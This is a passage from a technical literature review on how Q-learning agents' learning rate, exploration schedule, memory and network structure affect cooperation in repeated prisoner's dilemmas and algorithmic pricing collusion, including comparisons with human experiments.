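| R, P | R − P | 2(P − S) | Boltzmann | ε-greedy |
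|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 1 | 8 | 2 | 48, 50, 50, 50 | 48, 30, 1, 0 |
| 9, 2 | 7 | 4 | 1, 50, 49, 49 | 13, 2, 0, 0 |
| 6, 2 | 4 | 4 | 0, 0, 9, 10 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 6, 3 | 3 | 6 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The results at α = 1 fit the theory well. Lowering α made cooperation harder under Boltzmann exploration but easier under ε-greedy exploration.

The Boltzmann result arises partly because a small α makes defection harder to leave. If both players value cooperating at S, one round of accidental mutual cooperation raises that value to S + α(R − S). This exceeds P only if α is above (P − S)/(R − S), which is 0.22 in the second game. At α = 0.05 the players would need five such accidents, and each time one player cooperated alone in between, that player's value for cooperating would fall back towards S. The runs may also have been too short, since even in the first game the learners with α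 = 0.05 took a long time to start cooperating. For ε-greedy learners, a small α helps because a single defection no longer destroys cooperation.

Dolgopolov (2024), in *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma*, proved that as experimentation vanishes, a closed-form relation between the learning rate and the payoffs determines whether the players learn to cooperate or defect. The analysis also covers pairs whose members experiment in different ways. Waltman and Kaymak's inequality applies to the special case α = 1. The proof involves finding the stochastically stable states, in which the players still spend a positive share of their time as experimentation approaches zero. The calculation above is a simple example of this method because it compares the probabilities of the mistakes that lead out of each state.

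### Partial cooperation where the two values meet

Most simulations include enough exploration to matter, so Banchio and Mantegazza kept the exploration rate ε fixed and let the learning rate shrink towards zero, which replaces the random updates with their averages. They also assumed that both players start with the same values.

While both players prefer to cooperate, each updates its value for cooperating in a fraction 1 − ε/2 of rounds and its value for defecting in only ε/2. The few defections earn high payoffs, so the value of defecting rises to meet the value of cooperating. Once both players prefer to defect, the value of defecting falls quickly while the value of cooperating hardly changes. Both changes bring the two values closer together, and the players can settle where the values are equal, cooperating in some rounds and defecting in others.

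Let τ be the share of time in which they prefer to cooperate, and let v be the common Q-value times 1 − δ, which puts it on the scale of one round's payoff. At rest, the upward and downward pushes on each value must cancel:

τ(1 − ε/2)(c₁ − v) = (1 − τ)(ε/2)(v − c₂)

τ(ε/2)(d₁ − v) = (1 − τ)(1 − ε/2)(v − d₂)

Here c₁ and d₁ are the average payoffs from cooperating and defecting when the other player prefers to cooperate, and c₂ and d₂ are the averages when the other player prefers to defect. The discount factor no longer appears, so patience has no effect on τ in this model.

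Banchio and Mantegazza solved the model for the shared-pool game, where g is the factor by which the pool grows. Partial cooperation is possible when

ε < 1 − √((2 − g)/g).

The next table gives τ, calculated from their formula.

| ε | g = 1.2 | g = 1.5 | g = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 86% | 97% | 99% |
| 0.4 | defection only | 67% | 94% |
| Highest ε that allows cooperation | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.67 |

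More exploration reduces cooperation because players cooperate when they overestimate the payoff from cooperating, and exploration corrects that mistake. Players who often try cooperating during a spell of defection soon learn how low the payoff is.

Banchio and Mantegazza also give a condition for general payoffs. In the game with T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.2, the condition allows partial cooperation up to ε ≈ 0.49, whereas win-stay, lose-shift is unstable for Q-learners above 0.27. Memoryless cooperation can persist with more exploration because it doesn't have to be an equilibrium. However, some starting values lead to permanent defection even when ε is below the limit.

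Banchio and Mantegazza's simulations used α = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, with optimistic starting values and 100 runs of 100,000 rounds for each of 11 values of g. The learners settled on mutual defection only when g was low, and the share of time they spent cooperating was close to the predicted share. Equal starting values are a strong assumption, because real learners' values diverge as soon as one of them explores. With unequal starts the model becomes chaotic, but in the example they examined, the values stayed within 0.5% of each other more than 90% of the time. Coupling also appeared in simulations with unequal starts, though less often.

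### Does it last?

Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, reached the opposite conclusion about the long run. They showed that, with a fixed learning rate, the share of time spent outside mutual defection vanishes as the exploration rate approaches zero. This holds for any learning rate α and any discount factor δ below 1, which extends Waltman and Kaymak's result for ε-greedy learners.

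The proof again counts exploratory moves. Once both players have accurate values for mutual defection, they leave it only if both explore in the same round. But cooperation can break down through a series of single exploratory moves with long gaps between them. If only player 2 explores, player 1 takes the losses, and its value for cooperating falls a little further with each collapse. Eventually that value drops below the payoff from mutual defection, and player 1 stops returning to cooperation.

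Learners without memory can take extremely long to settle on defection, especially if they are patient. In the game with g = 1.8 and δ = 0.9, permanent mutual cooperation is worth 36 and permanent mutual defection 20. Suppose a learner values both actions at about 35 and cooperates with a defector. The update target is 1.8 + 0.9 × 35 = 33.3, so the loss barely lowers the value of cooperating. That value would have to drop below 20 before the learner stopped cooperating for good. At δ = 0 the target would be 1.8, which is below the 2 from mutual defection. Patience therefore prolongs cooperation even though neither player can threaten to punish the other.

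Xu and Zhao tested Banchio and Mantegazza's predictions in the same game, measuring how often players preferred cooperation in the last fifth of each run:

- Lowering ε from 0.1 to 0.00001 should have increased cooperation, but it reduced it for g up to 1.6.
- Lowering δ from 0.99 to 0.01 should have changed nothing, but it substantially reduced cooperation for g up to 1.6.
- Lowering α from 0.05 to 0.005, with ε at 0.00001, should have brought the results closer to the theory. Instead, cooperation appeared only for g of about 1.8 or more, compared with 1.6 before.

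The third test is only weak evidence against the averaged model. Averaging is accurate only if a learner explores many times before its values change much, which requires ε/2 to be large compared with α. The two were equal in Banchio and Mantegazza's main simulations. In the third test, α was 10,000 times as large as ε/2 at first and still 1,000 times as large after the reduction, so the averaged model was unlikely to apply.

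Averaging therefore suits learners that explore often relative to their learning rate, while Xu and Zhao's theorem describes those that explore very rarely. The theorem also provides little information about runs of ordinary length. In runs of a billion rounds with α = 0.05 and ε = 0.00001, cooperation was still present at the end in games with g of 1.6 or more.

### A different role for the learning rate

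Barfuss and Meylahn found that a small learning rate tends to favour cooperation between learners with one round of memory. The learning rate affects which of several equilibria these learners reach and how easily a chance event dislodges them from it. Memoryless learners have only one equilibrium, so the learning rate instead affects how long they can stay away from it.

A small learning rate α can help or hurt cooperation. It helped Waltman and Kaymak's ε-greedy learners but hurt their Boltzmann learners, and it hurt Xu and Zhao's learners when exploration was extremely rare. Xu and Zhao also found that the time until permanent defection can rise and fall as α changes. At δ = 0.99 and g = 1.4, learners with a larger α always reached defection sooner, but at g = 1.6 there was no simple pattern. A larger α speeds up the collapse of cooperation by making each loss count for more, but it also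 delays the collapse by making exploration more effective at restoring the value of an action that the learner had given up.

Batch size also matters because memoryless cooperation depends on updating the values of cooperating and defecting at different speeds, and large batches remove that difference. In an infinite batch, a learner samples both actions and moves both values the same fraction α of the way to their targets. The targets contain the same future term, and defecting has the higher average payoff, so the value of defecting must eventually exceed the value of cooperating and stay above it, for any learning rate and any starting values.

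Banchio and Mantegazza proved a general version of this result: learners that update all actions at the same speed learn to play a dominant strategy if there is one. A program can update all actions at the same speed without batches if it can calculate what the other action would have earned. In round 3 of the first example, each player would then also have lowered its value for cooperating, from 3.42 to 3.26. The value for defecting, 3.38, would have stayed higher, so cooperation would not have restarted.

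Goll and colleagues found that the same difference had caused errors in earlier theory. In several deterministic models of Q-learning, learners update every action at every step, an assumption that also removes the discount factor from the equations. Goll and colleagues' model keeps the unequal update speeds and produces the temporary cooperation and endless oscillations described earlier. The oscillations appear once the discount factor is high enough.

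### Is this really cooperation?

The players earn the rewards of cooperating, but neither is cooperating to avoid a lower payoff later. Each would earn more by defecting against the other's current behaviour but fails to learn this. Economists often reserve "collusion" for cases with a reward-and-punishment scheme. Banchio and Mantegazza quote Calvano and colleagues' 2020 work on pricing algorithms, which takes this view and excludes high prices that result from a failure to optimise. By that definition, spontaneous coupling is "collusion by mistake".

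Banchio and Mantegazza argue that this behaviour should still count as collusion. The mistake is systematic, customers pay the higher prices, and each collapse into mutual defection pushes the players back towards cooperation, much as a price war would in a cartel. An outside observer would see long periods of high prices and short price wars, a pattern that a deliberate cartel could also produce.

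This is a good reason for a regulator to care about memoryless learners, but the distinction still matters for anyone who wants cooperation to last. Two players using win-stay, lose-shift with accurate values have no reason to change, so better information doesn't undermine their cooperation, whereas memoryless cooperation disappears once the players estimate the values of both actions correctly. Goll and colleagues also warn that others can exploit memoryless cooperation. Bertrand and colleagues similarly distinguish their theorem from Banchio and Mantegazza's analysis, because the theorem applies to learners that remember one round and its proof covers the actual random updates instead of averages.

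*Learned Collusion* (2023) describes an intermediate case. Its players also choose actions from Q-values, but each can have a bias towards some actions, such as cooperating. The biases adjust over time, and the paper looks for their stable equilibria. In these equilibria, the biases strongly favour cooperation across many payoffs, whatever the initial Q-values. A player may misjudge individual actions in such an equilibrium, but it can't gain by changing its bias.

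## What happens when exploration fades out?

Memoryless learners can cooperate for a long time because they misjudge defection, and continued exploration eventually exposes the mistake. But many researchers let exploration fade out during learning, usually by setting the exploration rate in round t to

ε = exp(−βt).

The learners play entirely at random at first, then explore less and less until they almost stop. With β = 0.00001, the exploration rate falls to 1% after about 460,000 rounds. Economists mostly took this design from *AI, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), which applied it to pricing programs and varied α and β over a grid. Under such a schedule, a mistake a learner still holds when exploration ends can last forever.

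### Which values freeze

When exploration fades out, each learner makes only a limited number of exploratory moves. Once the exploration rate has fallen to ε, the learner will play its less valued action about ε/(2β) more times. With β = 0.00001 and ε = 1%, that is about 500 times, spread over all four states.

After the last exploratory move, two players with fixed strategies repeat a cycle of at most four states. They keep updating the values of the actions in that cycle, while all their other values stay frozen. If the frozen value of an untried action is too high and exceeds the value of the current action, the learner switches to it and corrects the error. If the frozen value is too low, the learner never tries the action, so the error remains.

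Cooperation can therefore last under weaker conditions than it can among learners that keep exploring. The accurate value of each action in the cycle only has to exceed the frozen value of the alternative, even if that frozen value is wrong. In the earlier memoryless example, two players valued cooperating at 3.6 and defecting at 3.5. If exploration had ended then, both would have cooperated forever, although defecting would have earned 3.8.

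### Twelve games

Kasberger and colleagues ran the largest study of fading exploration in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They combined three rewards for mutual cooperation (R = 32, 40 and 48) with four discount factors, keeping T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12. Their baseline learners remember one round and have α = 0.15 and β = 0.000521. With this β, exploration falls to 1% after about 8,800 rounds. Each learner makes only about 1,900 random choices in total, and half match the action it already prefers.

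For each game, 1,000 pairs of learners trained until neither player had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds, or until they had played a billion rounds. The table gives the average percentage of cooperative choices after training, with exploration switched off. The last two columns come from variants with more exploration.

| δ | R | People | Baseline learners | Fifty times as much exploration | Exploration never below 5% |
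|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 48 | 45 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 32 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 48 | 68 | 31 | 27 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 32 | 36 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 80 | 39 | 20 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 48 | 89 | 66 | 81 | 84 |
| 0.95 | 32 | 52 | 38 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 40 | 83 | 55 | 85 | 74 |
| 0.95 | 48 | 88 | 60 | 91 | 92 |

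Baseline cooperation rises with both R and δ, apart from a drop at R = 48 when δ goes from 0.9 to 0.95. Grim trigger is an equilibrium in every game except the first, so a cooperative equilibrium is not enough to produce cooperation.

Timing helps to explain the zeros. Early on, both players act almost at random, and the best reply to a random opponent is to defect in every state. Win-stay, lose-shift becomes stable only once exploration has fallen far enough. According to the earlier formula for Q-learning, that threshold is ε ≈ 0.46 when R = 48 and δ = 0.95, but only ε ≈ 0.04 when R = 40 and δ = 0.75. From then on, a baseline learner plays its less valued action about 440 more times in the first game and fewer than 40 more times in the second.

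Lack of time can't be the whole reason, because fifty times as much exploration didn't help in the second game. In that game, even without exploration, the two actions' values differ by as little as 1.25 for win-stay, lose-shift, but by at least 13 for always defect.

### Strategies that survive because nobody tests them

Because the learners remembered only one round, Kasberger and colleagues could read each learner's strategy directly from its Q-table. The next table shows how common the main strategies were, in percent, in the six baseline games with the most cooperation.

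| δ | R | Always defect | Cooperate only after mutual defection | Win-stay, lose-shift | Tit-for-tat | Always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 48 | 47 | 38 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 43 | 7 | 18 | 7 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 48 | 3 | 56 | 15 | 8 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 32 | 34 | 2 | 10 | 17 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 40 | 23 | 9 | 18 | 19 | 13 |
| 0.95 | 48 | 3 | 64 | 10 | 6 | 7 |

Most of the cooperative strategies in this table are not equilibria. Learners that kept exploring would find a better reply to tit-for-tat or to unconditional cooperation, but these learners stopped exploring before they found it.

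The most common cooperative strategy at R = 48 is to cooperate only after mutual defection. Two players who use it cooperate only half the time, and it becomes more common as δ rises from 0.9 to 0.95, which explains why cooperation falls. Learners reach this strategy by following the first part of the route from defection that Bertrand and colleagues described.

Either player could do better by defecting when it is about to cooperate. At R = 48 the gain is only 50 − 48 = 2, compared with a value of more than 700 at δ = 0.95, so a learner that makes few exploratory moves can easily miss it. At R = 40 the gain is 10, and far fewer learners end up with the strategy.

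Grim trigger is absent, although two grim-trigger players could cooperate forever once exploration had stopped. While exploration lasts, accidental defections keep pushing them into mutual defection, and they are usually still defecting when exploration ends. Kasberger and colleagues count a learner with a grim-trigger table as always defecting unless its pair ended in mutual cooperation. Some of the "always defect" learners therefore hold the grim-trigger strategy but are stuck in mutual defection.

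### Changing the settings

Slowing the decay of exploration to β = 0.0000104 raised cooperation in the three most favourable games and lowered it or left it at zero in the others. At this setting, learners make about fifty times as many random choices as in the baseline, and exploration takes 443,000 rounds to fall to 1%. Across the four games with δ of at least 0.9 and R of at least 40, the share of win-stay, lose-shift rose with each increase in exploration, and it became the most common strategy once learners explored five times as much as in the baseline.

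In the game with R = 32 and δ = 0.95, by contrast, 92% of these more exploratory learners always defected. Win-stay, lose-shift is not an equilibrium in this game, because at R = 32 it is unstable at every discount factor below 1, as shown earlier, so learners could gain by abandoning it. Kasberger and colleagues find the defection notable because they take the strategy to be an equilibrium there.

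A low learning rate reduced cooperation, unlike in the earlier studies of patient learners. In the same four favourable games, about 70% of learners always defected at α = 0.05, but only about 20% did at α = 0.1 or more. Exploration probably faded out before the slow learners had finished learning. After 20 updates, an entry's starting value has a weight of 36% at α = 0.05, compared with 4% at α = 0.15. Very fast learning may not help either. At δ = 0.9 and R = 40, cooperation was 16% at α = 0.05, about 40% at α = 0.15 and 20% at α = 0.25. Over all games and exploration levels, raising α from 0.05 to 0.25 increased cooperation by only about two percentage points for learners with one round of memory.

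The effect of memory on cooperation depended on how much the learners explored. Learners that remember two rounds have 32 Q-values, and those that remember three have 128, so Kasberger and colleagues slowed the decay of exploration to give each Q-value the same amount of random exploration. At the baseline level of exploration, cooperation at δ = 0.95 and R = 48 fell from 60% with one round of memory to 49% with two and 46% with three. At the highest level, learners with two rounds of memory cooperated 97–100% of the time in the three most favourable games.

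Starting values mattered less. The baseline values are close to 6/(1 − δ), half the value of being exploited forever. Raising them to 50/(1 − δ), the value of exploiting the other player forever, increased cooperation at δ = 0.95 from 55% to 71% for R = 40 and from 60% to 75% for R = 48. None of the six sets of starting values produced more than 3% cooperation at δ = 0.5. Schaefer also found that starting values affect how often learners cooperate more than they affect which games make cooperation possible.

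Slower decay also has a drawback, because random play earns less than cooperation. In *Beyond Human Intervention*, Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025) varied β in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with T = 0, R = −1, P = −2, S = −3 and δ = 0.95, averaging 20 runs per setting. The learners generally came to cooperate. Learners with β = 0.0001 did not settle on a single outcome, but their total reward after a million rounds was about 17% higher than for learners that explored for longer and reached full cooperation.

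The direction of this result is more informative than the 17%, because adding a constant to every payoff would change that percentage without changing the game. The cooperation also may not have been robust, because T + P equals 2R, which makes win-stay, lose-shift unstable at any discount factor below 1. The pairs must have relied on a harsher punishment, such as grim trigger, or on values that stopped changing before the learners could correct them.

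### People cooperate more, but in similar games

Kasberger and colleagues ran new experiments with 240 people for the four games with δ of at least 0.9 and R of at least 40. They took data for the other eight games from earlier studies. In the new experiments, people played up to 15 games, each with a randomly chosen partner.

People cooperated more than the baseline learners in all twelve games, and significantly more in eight. On average, people cooperated 54% of the time and the learners 25%. The count of eight understates the difference because the statistical test compares ranks, not averages. For example, at δ = 0.9 and R = 40, people cooperated 41 percentage points more than the learners, but the difference was not significant. The learners' cooperation rate there averaged 39% with a standard deviation of 45 points, which means many pairs must have cooperated either almost always or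 almost never. The six groups of people, all near 80%, ranked above the pairs that defected but below those that cooperated.

With fifty times as much exploration, the learners overtook people in only two games, those with δ = 0.95 and R = 40 or 48, by two and four points. When they also had two rounds of memory, they overtook people at δ = 0.9 and R = 48 too, and led by 11 to 14 points in the three games. But Kasberger and colleagues tested 25 combinations of learning rate and exploration with each of the three memory lengths, and in every case people led by an average of 20 to 50 points across the twelve games.

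People and the programs also used different strategies to cooperate. In the four new experiments, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and their close variants accounted for 83–95% of people's estimated strategies, and win-stay, lose-shift did not appear. People also arrived with experience of cooperating, and cooperated 68–73% of the time in their first game, whereas the programs began with random play.

People changed partners between games, but each program kept the same one. To check whether this difference explains the gap, Kasberger and colleagues also trained programs in groups of ten that changed partners. Cooperation fell below 10% except at δ = 0.95 with R = 40 or 48, and most of the remaining cooperation came from grim trigger. A new game lets grim-trigger players cooperate again after a breakdown, but this can't be the only reason for the shift to grim trigger, because pairs that restarted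 with the same partner still relied mainly on win-stay, lose-shift and on cooperating only after mutual defection.

These results are compatible with Schaefer's finding of a correlation above 0.8 between cooperation among people and among Q-learners, because correlation measures whether two sets of rates rise and fall together, regardless of how far apart they are. In Kasberger and colleagues' per-game averages for twelve games, the correlation between people and baseline learners is 0.87, even though people cooperate 29 percentage points more on average.

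Schaefer's measure also hides differences in how much people and Q-learners cooperate. For people, it is the share who cooperated in the first round of their seventh game. For Q-learners, it is the share of cooperative strategy pairs, averaged over the 100 simulated settings most similar to each experiment. As noted earlier, the Q-learner measure counts some pairs as fully cooperative even though they cooperate only half the time. The correlation can be high even when errors for single games are large. At δ = 0.75 and R = 40, people cooperated 60% of the time and baseline learners 0.35%.

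People may not cooperate more than programs in other settings. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), by Werner, finds that programs can collude more than people in a simple market game. The most successful programs in that game learned win-stay, lose-shift.

### Does fading exploration create the cooperation?

If learners can settle on a mistaken policy as exploration fades, their cooperation may result from the exploration schedule. Abada and Lambin (2020; journal version 2023) simulated programs that trade stored electricity and argued that apparent collusion could come from imperfect exploration rather than sophisticated strategy.

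*Less than meets the eye* (Lambin, 2024) explains how this could happen in pricing games. Programs that train together first learn what each price earns while their rivals are also experimenting. Those estimates change slowly and can be far from what the prices would earn against rivals that have stopped experimenting. As exploration fades for everyone at once, a program may never discover that it could gain by cutting its price alone. On this account, the programs do behave in ways that look like punishment, but this behaviour doesn't keep prices high. In support, Lambin shows that programs without memory, which cannot punish, also reach high prices in the market of Calvano and colleagues.

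The argument needs an extra step in the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting earns more than cooperating even against a random opponent. Early exploration therefore favours defection, and something else must first make cooperating look better. In *Collusion by mistake*, Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024) assume that cooperating does look better at some point. They show that two memoryless Q-learners never learn to defect if exploration decays too quickly, and do not end up cooperating if exploration stays constant. They also simulated learners with one round of memory in a market where firms choose quantities. Cooperation fell as they raised the final exploration rate from 0.1% to 1% and 10%.

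Cooperation can survive constant exploration, however. Studies by Schaefer, by Barfuss and Meylahn, and by Meylahn and Schäfer all found cooperation among learners that remembered one round and never stopped exploring. In simulations in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, even memoryless pairs with constant exploration alternated between phases of mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The proof by Abada and colleagues may not apply to such pairs, because it replaces random learning with averages and makes assumptions about the learning rates.

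The most direct test is in the last column of the table of twelve games, where exploration never fell below 5% during training. Cooperation dropped from 38% to 0.4% at R = 32 and δ = 0.95, and from 39% to 3% at R = 40 and δ = 0.9, so the objection is probably right about these games. But in the three most favourable games, cooperation rose to between 74% and 92%, and more learners used win-stay, lose-shift or always cooperated. Fading exploration can't have created the cooperation in those three games, and it reduced cooperation in the baseline by preserving pairs that cooperated only half the time.

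These runs are not exactly comparable with the baseline, because exploration also decayed more slowly (β = 0.0000231). Kasberger and colleagues describe this as the baseline amount of exploration, but according to their own list of settings it is more than twenty times the baseline amount. The slower decay doesn't weaken the reply to the objection, since the players kept exploring at 5% until training ended.

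Meylahn and Schäfer's boundary predicts that defection dominates at R = 40 no matter how patient the learners are, yet cooperation reached 74% at δ = 0.95. They tested the boundary only up to δ = 0.85, and it was less accurate at low exploration rates, so it may not apply to these settings.

Other evidence suggests that memoryless learners and learners with memory cooperate for different reasons. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) let pricing programs update at random times instead of always together. Memoryless programs stopped colluding when they seldom updated together, but programs with memory, which could see their rival's current price, kept colluding. Exploration faded out for the programs with memory and stayed constant for the memoryless ones, so this experiment alone doesn't rule out Lambin's explanation for the programs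 with memory.

Abada and colleagues recommend checking whether cooperation comes from too little exploration before asking whether it is genuine collusion. For learners that remember only the previous round, a suitable check is to keep exploration going and see whether the cooperation lasts.

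## Do the results hold beyond two identical table-based learners?

Most of the simulations described so far paired two learners that had the same learning rate α, exploration rate ε and discount factor δ, and that stored their values in small tables. Real programs may differ in all these respects, because rival companies choose their settings separately, one program may deal with many others at once, and large problems need neural networks instead of tables.

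### Would a designer keep cooperative settings?

Settings that make two programs cooperate are unlikely to last if either designer can earn more by changing their own program's settings. The table shows whether changing the exploration rate raises a program's payoff when both programs use win-stay, lose-shift. It gives the program's average payoff per round in the game with T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.2.

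| | Other program: ε = 0 | Other program: ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Own program: ε = 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Own program: ε = 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.88 |

Each designer earns slightly more by turning exploration off, whatever the other does. Most of the benefit goes to the other designer, whose payoff rises by about 0.1, because a random defection lowers the other program's payoff much more than the defector's own. Selfish designers therefore have a weak reason to choose the low exploration rates that help cooperation last. But this calculation assumes that the programs already cooperate, and they may need exploration to start cooperating.

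Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, simulated the choice of settings as a game between two designers. Each designer picks α, ε and δ for a Q-learner, with ten possible values for each, so there are a million possible pairs of settings. The researchers ran each pair 40 times, and in each run the two Q-learners set prices against each other for 40,000 rounds. Each designer's payoff is its Q-learner's average profit over all the rounds, including those spent learning.

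The game has a single equilibrium, in which both designers choose α = 0.12, ε = 0.278 and δ = 0.22. Prices are then noisy and only slightly above the competitive level. Some other pairs of settings are efficient, meaning that neither designer could earn more without the other earning less, but they all give the two programs different settings. The program that earns more learns slowly, explores little and gives little weight to future profits, while the other learns fast, explores often and gives future profits more weight. Carissimo and colleagues conclude that strongly collusive prices require designers to coordinate their settings, which they regard as explicit collusion.

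This conclusion doesn't transfer easily to the prisoner's dilemma. The pricing learners see the rival's last price but not their own. In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner with that memory could not represent win-stay, lose-shift or grim trigger, because both also depend on the player's own last action. The temptation to undercut is also very large. Two sellers who charge 3 earn 4.5 each, but one who undercuts to 2 earns 8. One round at the competitive price of 1 would then cost the undercutter 2, less than the 3.5 it gained.

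Carissimo and colleagues' simulations also barely covered the settings that favour cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The only exploration rates below 0.1 were 0 and about 0.056, and the simulations ran for 40,000 rounds, far fewer than the million that Barfuss and Meylahn's online learners needed. This may be why Carissimo and colleagues found competitive prices when α and ε were both close to zero.

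The designers' choices also depend on whether losses during learning count. When Carissimo and colleagues scored only the final strategies, the equilibrium moved to ε = 0.44 and δ = 0.99, meaning that designers chose patient programs that explored often. Carissimo and colleagues also argue that it is not rational to let exploration fade out, but their simulations don't test this directly because designers could choose only constant rates.

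*Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (2025) reports a similar conflict among programs that choose routes through a road network. The equal settings that sustained cooperation were not an equilibrium between designers. In the equilibria, the programs had unequal settings and cooperated little or not at all.

### Choosing a program that is already trained

A company might train its program in advance and choose only how fast it keeps learning. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, studied this choice in a pricing game. They trained 500 pairs of Q-learners and sorted the resulting strategies by how well they colluded with their training partner and how well they withstood an opponent trying to exploit them. Each company picks a type of strategy and a learning rate of 0.5, 0.05 or 0.005. Two programs that did not train together then play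 10,000 rounds, or about three months if prices change every 15 minutes.

Luo and colleagues measured collusion on a scale from 0% for competitive profits to 100% for monopoly profits. When both sellers had a cost of 1, collusion was about 70% in one equilibrium, where both designers chose a collusive but exploitable strategy with α = 0.5, and about 50% in another, where they chose at random among several options. Collusion was lower when both costs were 0.8, and it did not persist when one seller had a cost of 1 and the other 0.8. With these unequal costs, the lower-cost seller mostly chose a less collusive strategy with α = 0.005.

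No single learning rate was best. Exploitable strategies did better with fast learning because it let them adapt before they lost much. Robust strategies did better with slow learning, which preserved what they already did well.

Luo and colleagues also give a small example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which two programs cooperate in equilibrium. One starts with win-stay, lose-shift and keeps learning, while the other sticks to tit-for-tat. But Luo and colleagues describe always defecting as a best reply to win-stay, lose-shift, which can be true only where win-stay, lose-shift is not stable. The example therefore doesn't cover the games in which earlier studies found the most robust cooperation.

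The two pricing studies probably reached different results because they gave designers different options. Luo and colleagues fixed δ at 0.95 and offered strategies from pairs that had trained together with identical settings, so much of the coordination took place before the designers chose anything. In the study by Carissimo and colleagues, designers started with untrained programs and chose to make them short-sighted. A more relevant test for the prisoner's dilemma would let designers choose settings for learners that remember both players' last actions and play for millions of rounds.

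### Many neighbours

With two players, a learner can punish a defector by defecting in return. In a larger group, it often has to choose one action towards everyone, so it can't punish a defector without also hurting cooperators.

*Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (Ku, Ou and colleagues, 2026) studies 2,500 Q-learners on a 50 × 50 grid, with between 1 and 12 neighbours each. A learner plays the same action against all its neighbours and receives the average payoff. Its state is the number of neighbours that cooperated in the last round. The payoffs were T = 1.1, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.1. The usual settings were α = 0.1, δ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, and each run lasted two million rounds.

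A high discount factor still helped on the grid, but it had to be much higher than two players would need. Cooperation was negligible for every number of neighbours when δ was 0.7 or less. For two players with these payoffs, win-stay, lose-shift is stable above δ = 0.1 without exploration, and Meylahn and Schäfer's boundary predicts that cooperation dominates above about δ = 0.2 when ε = 0.01.

A higher α reduced cooperation among learners with few neighbours, as it usually does for two patient players, but increased it among those with many. Ku and colleagues attribute this to a lack of samples. A learner with 3 neighbours has eight Q-values, while one with 12 has 26, and some of its states hardly ever occur.

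A rough calculation supports this explanation. With 12 neighbours, learners seldom cooperated twice in a row and switched actions in about 14% of rounds, which implies that they cooperated about 7% of the time. If neighbours cooperate independently at that rate, exactly five of the twelve will cooperate in about one round in 1,250. A learner at ε = 0.01 then tries its less valued action in that state only about eight times in two million rounds. Eight updates move the action's estimated value 57% of the way to a fixed target at α = 0.1, but more than 99% at α = 0.5. With 3 neighbours, the learner would try its less valued action more than 200 times even in the state where all three cooperate, enough for it to learn that action's value even with a small α.

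Cooperation was highest with 3 neighbours, but even then spells of cooperation lasted only about 6 rounds and spells of defection about 15, which suggests that learners cooperated in less than a third of rounds. The low cooperation with only 1 or 2 neighbours may have a separate cause. Each learner picks its neighbours at random, so it may observe a neighbour that doesn't observe it back, and it cannot influence that neighbour.

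More neighbours can also mean more samples if the learner's table doesn't grow with them. Geng and colleagues studied a public goods game in which each group member can contribute to a pool that is multiplied and shared equally. The multiplier is higher in a prosperous environment (r₁) than in a degraded one (r₂). Each defector makes degradation more likely, and the environment recovers only if everyone cooperates. Learners see only which of the two environments they are in, so they need four Q-values however many neighbours they have.

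In this game, learners in sparser networks began to cooperate sooner. They had fewer interactions per batch, so their estimates were noisier, and this noise helped them stop defecting. Small batches can have the same effect in two-player games.

Geng and colleagues also derived how large a group can be if its members are to keep cooperating. In a prosperous group of n members, a lone defector saves its contribution of 1 but loses the r₁/n that it would have got back. It also degrades the environment with probability 1/n, which costs it r₁ − r₂ in the next round. Defecting therefore doesn't pay if

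n < r₁ + δ(r₁ − r₂).

They also require δ(r₁ − r₂) to be at least 1, which ensures that members cooperate in the degraded environment too. With r₁ = 3.5 and r₂ = 1.5, groups of up to five can keep cooperating at δ = 0.9, and groups of up to four at δ = 0.5. Patience therefore helps in groups as well, although here the punishment for defecting comes from the environment.

### Separating out the effect of reputation

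Some grid models also give each learner a reputation, which rises when it cooperates and falls when it defects. *Emergence of cooperation*, the reputation model mentioned earlier, uses a 100 × 100 grid and finds cooperation only where α is small and δ is large. But each learner's reward combines its own payoff with its neighbours' average payoff, which receives more weight when the neighbours have better reputations.

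This can remove the dilemma altogether. The payoffs are T = 1 + b, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −b, so cooperating always costs a learner b. Each learner has four neighbours, and its cooperation raises their average payoff by (1 + b)/4. If the weight on the neighbours' payoffs is w, cooperating raises the learner's immediate reward when w(1 + b)/4 is greater than (1 − w)b, or

w > 4b/(1 + 5b).

At b = 0.42, the value used to map the effects of α and δ, this threshold is 0.54. Reputations start at 0.5 on average, so a small improvement makes cooperation the better choice even for a learner that ignores the future. The map still shows that fast, short-sighted learners fail to cooperate, but it can't show how much cooperation there would be without reputation.

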